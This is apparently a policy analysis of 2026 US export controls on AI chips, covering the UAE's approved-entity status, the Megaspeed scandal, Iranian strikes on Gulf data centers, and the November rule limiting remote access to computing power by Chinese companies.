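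Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) pointed out that BIS has to approve recipients by name before they can get chips and military goods without a license, correcting some news coverage that said the whole UAE was exempt. A private Emirati bank that wants its own GB300s still needs a license, and so does a European cloud company building in Dubai. Steptoe (2026) warned exporters that approved buyers also have to follow the EAR's restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users. BIS expected the whole rule to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, though a single application can cover a billion dollars' worth of chips.

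Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The 30-day limit is about half the average wait for an ordinary license in 2025. BIS must notify the applicant within five days of the decision. The process does not require consultation with the Defense or Energy Departments, which normally help review export licenses. BIS said it would weigh American security and foreign policy interests, along with the applicant's record and ability to comply, but it published no security standard that a data center has to meet.

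### G42's deadline and MGX

G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received approval for 270 days. BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that if they have not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define the phrase. The condition does not appear in the regulation itself, under which the approval ends on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So even after a change of ownership, G42 would probably want written confirmation from BIS that its approval continues.

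Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Five days after the rule took effect, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. A majority sale would give Washington more oversight of G42. But a company with mostly American shareholders can still take direction from Abu Dhabi, so the amount of oversight would depend largely on who controls the board and the data centers.

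In one sentence of the preamble, BIS also promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, for chips and servers going to the UAE. MGX is not on the approved list and still needs licenses. The promise drew attention because MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

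Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, linked both companies to Sheikh Tahnoon, who secretly held a 49 percent stake in World Liberty. She said Trump had made $263 million from the deal. At the July 14 hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Kessler whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick.

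### What the United States gave up and what it got

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in Just Security that the administration had given away its control over computing power in the UAE while asking for very little in return.

First, the security conditions on earlier shipments, including the limits on Chinese companies' remote access, lapsed with the licenses. The text of the rule supports this, since it did not replace them with a general security standard, a reporting duty or a limit on quantity. The rule required every end user to be on the list but did not say whether a customer who rents chips over the internet counts as one. Later in 2026, BIS addressed remote access with a worldwide limit.

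BIS kept some protections. It has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities against smuggling. Anyone who knowingly takes part in a violation is still liable. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that Emirati companies built for their earlier licenses to shape what the US government asks of others. BIS also has some leverage over G42 because it can let the approval lapse at the April 2027 deadline.

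The critics wrote that companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips. That is legally correct, but G42 would need enough data center capacity to run them. At Soliman's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, two million chips would need 4 gigawatts, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is only 1 gigawatt.

The second point was that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions in return only that the UAE "reaffirmed" its investment commitments, including the matching investment in American data centers. That has some value, particularly if the first promise was vague, but the UAE had already made that promise in May 2025. BIS also cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but did not identify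 anything new the UAE had agreed to do.

Most of BIS's justification concerned the wider alliance. It cited the UAE's 2024 designation as a Major Defense Partner, its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) likewise attributes the new status to decades of cooperation under six American presidents. BIS also valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes a sum of that size as a pledge, which fits better with what the UAE promised in 2025.

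These are good reasons to reward an ally, and they may explain the decision better than anything about chips. They don't show that chips in the UAE are less likely to end up in Chinese hands than they were a year earlier. In an August 19 letter, Rep. Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked Lutnick which changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded his department that the risk was gone, and requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

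Supporters of the rule can reasonably say that it ended a long delay. Officials in the administration had disagreed over licenses for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate. The change helps buyers plan data centers, but those debates also gave officials a chance to object to particular shipments.

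Third, the critics predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for the same treatment. They have good grounds. Israel fought Iran alongside the United States, so BIS's main argument for the UAE applies to Israel at least as well. BIS also admitted the UAE to A:5 while it was outside the multilateral regimes, so it can hardly require the others to join first. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for such cases. It also reports that Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule, so a government that wanted better access would have to negotiate for it.

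### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

By the time the UAE got its new status, Iran had shown it could hit the data centers themselves. On March 1, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

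Drone activity disrupted Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain again later that month, and the company urged customers to move their work elsewhere, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the OpenAI data center under construction on the Abu Dhabi campus.

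Customer screening and American operators don't protect against this. In March, Iran hit data centers run by an American company. The EAR can't address the danger either, except by limiting how much computing power goes to the region, as the diffusion rule's caps would have done.

The war also threatened the UAE's main commercial advantage, speed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to compare a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years of operation. Before the war, the UAE ranked first and the United States second, largely because a major project took about 22 months to get running in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Because the chips earn so much money, a one-year delay in the United States costs about $550 million in the model, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion.

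The model includes two war scenarios:

| | Short war | Long war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE returns compared with the US | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the UAE would fall to sixth place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these results highly uncertain, and a subsidy or a better site could close a gap of 1.7 percent. But their assumed insurance rate may be too low. They cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage, or 5 percent. An operator that insured its whole investment at that rate every year would pay five to ten times what they assumed.

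GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimated that total costs in the two countries were similar, but did not account for differences in how long very large sites wait for a grid connection. If that is right, the UAE had little to offer beyond speed, money and access to the region's customers, and the war made the speed doubtful.

Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Gulf governments have nevertheless continued with their plans. Satellite images suggested that work on Stargate UAE was continuing in July. But Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March, and the American cloud companies that BIS had just exempted from licensing would have to decide whether to put more chips within range of Iranian missiles.

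## The formal repeal and the limits on remote access, May to November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS repealed most of the AI diffusion rule, eighteen months after it stopped enforcing the rule. In the same regulation, BIS set the first general limit on how much computing power data centers abroad can provide to Chinese companies and required licenses for AI chips going to five more countries.

### A rule that was still law

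BIS had suspended the diffusion rule by announcement and never published the regulation it had promised to formalize the change. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency has to send a rule to Congress before the rule can take effect. BIS had not done so, so the diffusion rule was still law.

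GAO can't force an agency to act on such a finding, and the caps remained unenforced. But a company that had shipped 5,000 H100s to a Polish buyer in the past year still needed a license under the text of the EAR, even though BIS said it didn't. BIS can generally seek penalties for five years after a violation, so the company was relying on a promise that a later administration might not keep.

The confusion was more serious for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had needed a license because its parent was in China. The diffusion rule then replaced the older requirements with a single worldwide requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, it was no longer clear which provision covered the Malaysian subsidiary.

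On May 31, BIS said that such subsidiaries still needed licenses, which would mean the suspension had never opened a loophole. This made clear what BIS would enforce, but the legal position was weaker. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it had been unclear since May 2025 which of the diffusion rule's provisions codifying earlier BIS guidance remained valid. The law firm also describes the November rule as restoring the older license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which suggests that the text of the EAR needed correcting.

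In *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Kessler of helping Nvidia work around export controls and of ignoring both smuggling and loopholes through which Blackwell chips reached China. The Commerce Department disputed this.

### Megaspeed and the dispute inside the administration

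The November rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and a large Nvidia customer. In 2024, Commerce investigators began examining whether it was routing Nvidia chips to China. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects their accounts. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly emailed BIS officials to say Kessler had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The officials declined to meet him. Hours after they forwarded the emails, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book." Commerce later paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which took over with a criminal investigation. Prosecutors have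 announced no charges.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports to China (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The matter became a political crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China.

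The main question for export policy was why BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). He repeated the complaint on television on November 13, saying that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list the company for months, but "Commerce BIS has the pen" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Three days later, Trump said of Lutnick that "he might have delayed it."

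Bessent also said Trump had made it clear that "China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s." That was not quite the policy. Since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security had been willing to consider licenses for sales of the somewhat better H200 to China, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The license conditions in the Federal Register include a test of every shipment by an outside laboratory and a list of remote users from China and seven other countries.

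Commerce finally blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, a few hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026). The company now needs a license to obtain advanced chips, but the listing does not affect chips that may already have gone to China.

The scandal involved two separate problems. Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, so if Megaspeed did it, the failure was in enforcement. Renting a Chinese company chips located in Singapore or Malaysia was mostly legal, and only a new rule could stop it.

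### Kessler's part in the November rule

BIS released the new rule on November 15. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is unusual because BIS normally writes the export regulations itself, and Treasury usually handles financial sanctions.

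The statement is probably incomplete. Shortly before the release, two people familiar with the process said the Commerce Department was finalizing a rule on remote access, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. BIS staff may well have had a draft that the other two bodies took over and rewrote. BIS did not explain when those bodies became involved or why it made their involvement public.

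Kessler told Congress in July not to expect a replacement for the diffusion rule. Four months later, his bureau published a major regulation and attributed it to others. This suggests that he had lost control of the most important AI chip rule of his tenure. It is not evidence that he opposed the rule, and no official has publicly said that he did.

Kessler was still in office in early December. In a reply to Mast quoted in Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026), the Commerce Department said Lutnick "has full confidence" in Kessler's leadership of BIS. It also said that Kessler had made export controls stronger than ever, and that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But one or two big settlements can account for most of a year's total, and penalties are a poor measure of how many chips reached China. In CBS News'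 *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former officials alleged micromanagement at the department and failures to act on evidence of smuggling. Lutnick is due to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The regulation is an interim final rule, published at 91 FR 74970 according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). It therefore took effect at once, and BIS is collecting comments until January 19, 2027.

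BIS removed the worldwide licensing system and several of the diffusion rule's license exceptions. It also deleted the export classification for model weights, so the EAR no longer require a license specifically because a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The general restrictions on military and weapons uses still apply.

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule. One is a license exception for manufacturing, which lets companies send controlled items abroad for developing, producing or storing chips if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The other is the worldwide reach of the rule that puts foreign-made chips under the EAR when they depend on American technology. BIS needed that reach because its new limit on remote access applies worldwide.

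BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. It presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data center chip unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise, and it reduced the ways they can show this when the chip's designer is not on its approved or authorized lists. The change is aimed at Chinese companies that seek computing power another way, by having foreign factories make chips the companies designed themselves.

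### How the limit on remote access works

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company access to chips that Nvidia could not ship to China.

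Under the new rule, BIS still does not treat the rental as an export. But it requires a license for the chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

The number of chips this allows depends on the model:

| Chip | Approximate TPP each | Chips in 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
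| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| GB200 | 39,500 | 300 |

The GB200 figure uses Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ratio of 2.5 H100s per chip. The limit is less than half the diffusion rule's yearly exemption for small orders.

Twelve million TPP is also far too little to train a frontier model. With 16-bit numbers, it comes to about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take a little over four years, and a real training run would take longer because chips run well below their rated speed during training. A Chinese company could still use 760 H100s to serve a model to customers or adapt an existing one.

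Three features make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers," meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A cloud company can't simply spread a Chinese customer over five connected buildings.
- A later change of use counts. An operator that imports chips for European customers and then rents them to a Chinese one above the limit needs a license, even if it was not part of the original sale.
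- The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so building the chips into someone else's server does not help.

Cloud companies have a strong incentive to stay under the limit. An operator that exceeds it would need licenses for all new advanced chips at its linked sites, including those meant for non-Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster therefore advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

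Companies can still get around the rule. The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, so one with Chinese founders that moves its head office to Singapore and has no Chinese parent would seem to fall outside the rule. A customer could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, though it would be hard to use them together for one large training run. Because the rule works through exports, it does not appear to restrict what a Chinese company rents from a data center in the United States.

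Operators that already provided more than 12 million TPP to such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions." BIS can't easily take back chips that are already running, so it is threatening to cut off the operator's supply of new ones. The rule also exempts commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose what users of a shopping or video app see, but Morrison Foerster says the exception's interaction with the 90-day provision needs attention.

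### The five new countries

BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The diffusion rule would have put all five in its middle tier. After the suspension, exports to most buyers in these countries again needed no license.

The requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, though the exporter has to report those transactions. The result, as of late November, is a set of rules that depends on both the country and the nationality of the buyer:

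| Destination | Local buyer | American buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, Portugal and most other countries | No license | No license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand | License | No license, but the exporter reports |
| Saudi Arabia and others in D:1 or D:4 | License | License |
| UAE | License unless on the approved list | License unless on the approved list |
| China and others in D:5 | License | License |

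The limit on remote access also applies everywhere. Microsoft can import chips into Malaysia without a license unless it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

There is a security argument for favoring American operators, since BIS can reach their executives and records more easily than those of a company in Jakarta. It also gives them a commercial advantage over local cloud companies, which must wait for licenses. The five governments may resent this as a downgrade, the same criticism BIS had made of the diffusion rule. However, the new version has no caps and affects far fewer countries.

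It may not catch a determined smuggler either, because someone who can set up a front company in Singapore can try to set one up in Delaware. BIS will depend on exporters to notice such companies and on its own staff to read the reports.

### Approved companies in the UAE

The limit almost certainly covers the UAE's approved entities. BIS exempted them from licensing in July but provided that approval does not override the EAR's end-use controls, and the November limit is an end-use control that applies worldwide. If G42 or Microsoft wanted to rent a Chinese company 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, it would need a license.

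This partly answers the criticism that BIS gave up its restrictions on Chinese remote access when the UAE's license conditions lapsed. G42's free allowance is about 300 GB200s, less than 1 percent of the chips it was permitted to buy in 2025. But the old conditions were never published, so it is impossible to tell whether the new limit is stricter or looser. The new limit also doesn't bring back regular reporting or inspections, so BIS would have to learn from some other source that G42 had exceeded it.

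The November rule does not settle whether G42's other remote customers, such as a Kenyan company renting its chips, must be on the approved list.

### The arguments over the rule

BIS defends the limit by arguing that a Chinese company that may not buy a chip should not be able to get the same computing power from a data center across the border. The location of the chips makes little difference when training a model for military use. Mast argues more broadly against supplying China at all, and compares advanced chips to fighter jets, which he says the United States would never sell to Beijing to raise a contractor's profits.

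Huang has long argued the opposite, that keeping China dependent on American technology is better than pushing it to develop its own. This argument is stronger for rentals than for sales, because an operator can cut off a remote customer but can't recover a chip from China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had opposed a total ban partly for that reason. They wanted to prohibit particular uses, but BIS chose to limit quantity. Quantity is easier to check than a customer's purposes, and the limit is low enough to prevent frontier training. But it also stops a Chinese retailer from renting 2,000 H100s for harmless work unless BIS grants a license or an exception applies.

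Industry lawyers have focused on the details. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be major subjects of the public comments. The firm describes the 12 million TPP threshold as a total for all customers from the restricted countries, while Wiley describes it as computing power provided to "an entity." The difference could matter a good deal, because if the threshold applies to each entity separately, a data center could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each.

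Morrison Foerster also calls several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese remote customers "significant but contestable." Operators had good reason to rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they can cite in their defense. BIS can respond that it warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies might violate the existing controls on military and weapons uses. But under that warning, a violation required knowledge of a forbidden use, and the warning would not make an ordinary rental illegal after the fact.

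Companies that want to continue existing services have little time. Licenses took an average of 62 days in 2025, according to Warren's figures, and the 90-day period for those services ends only four weeks after the comment period closes.
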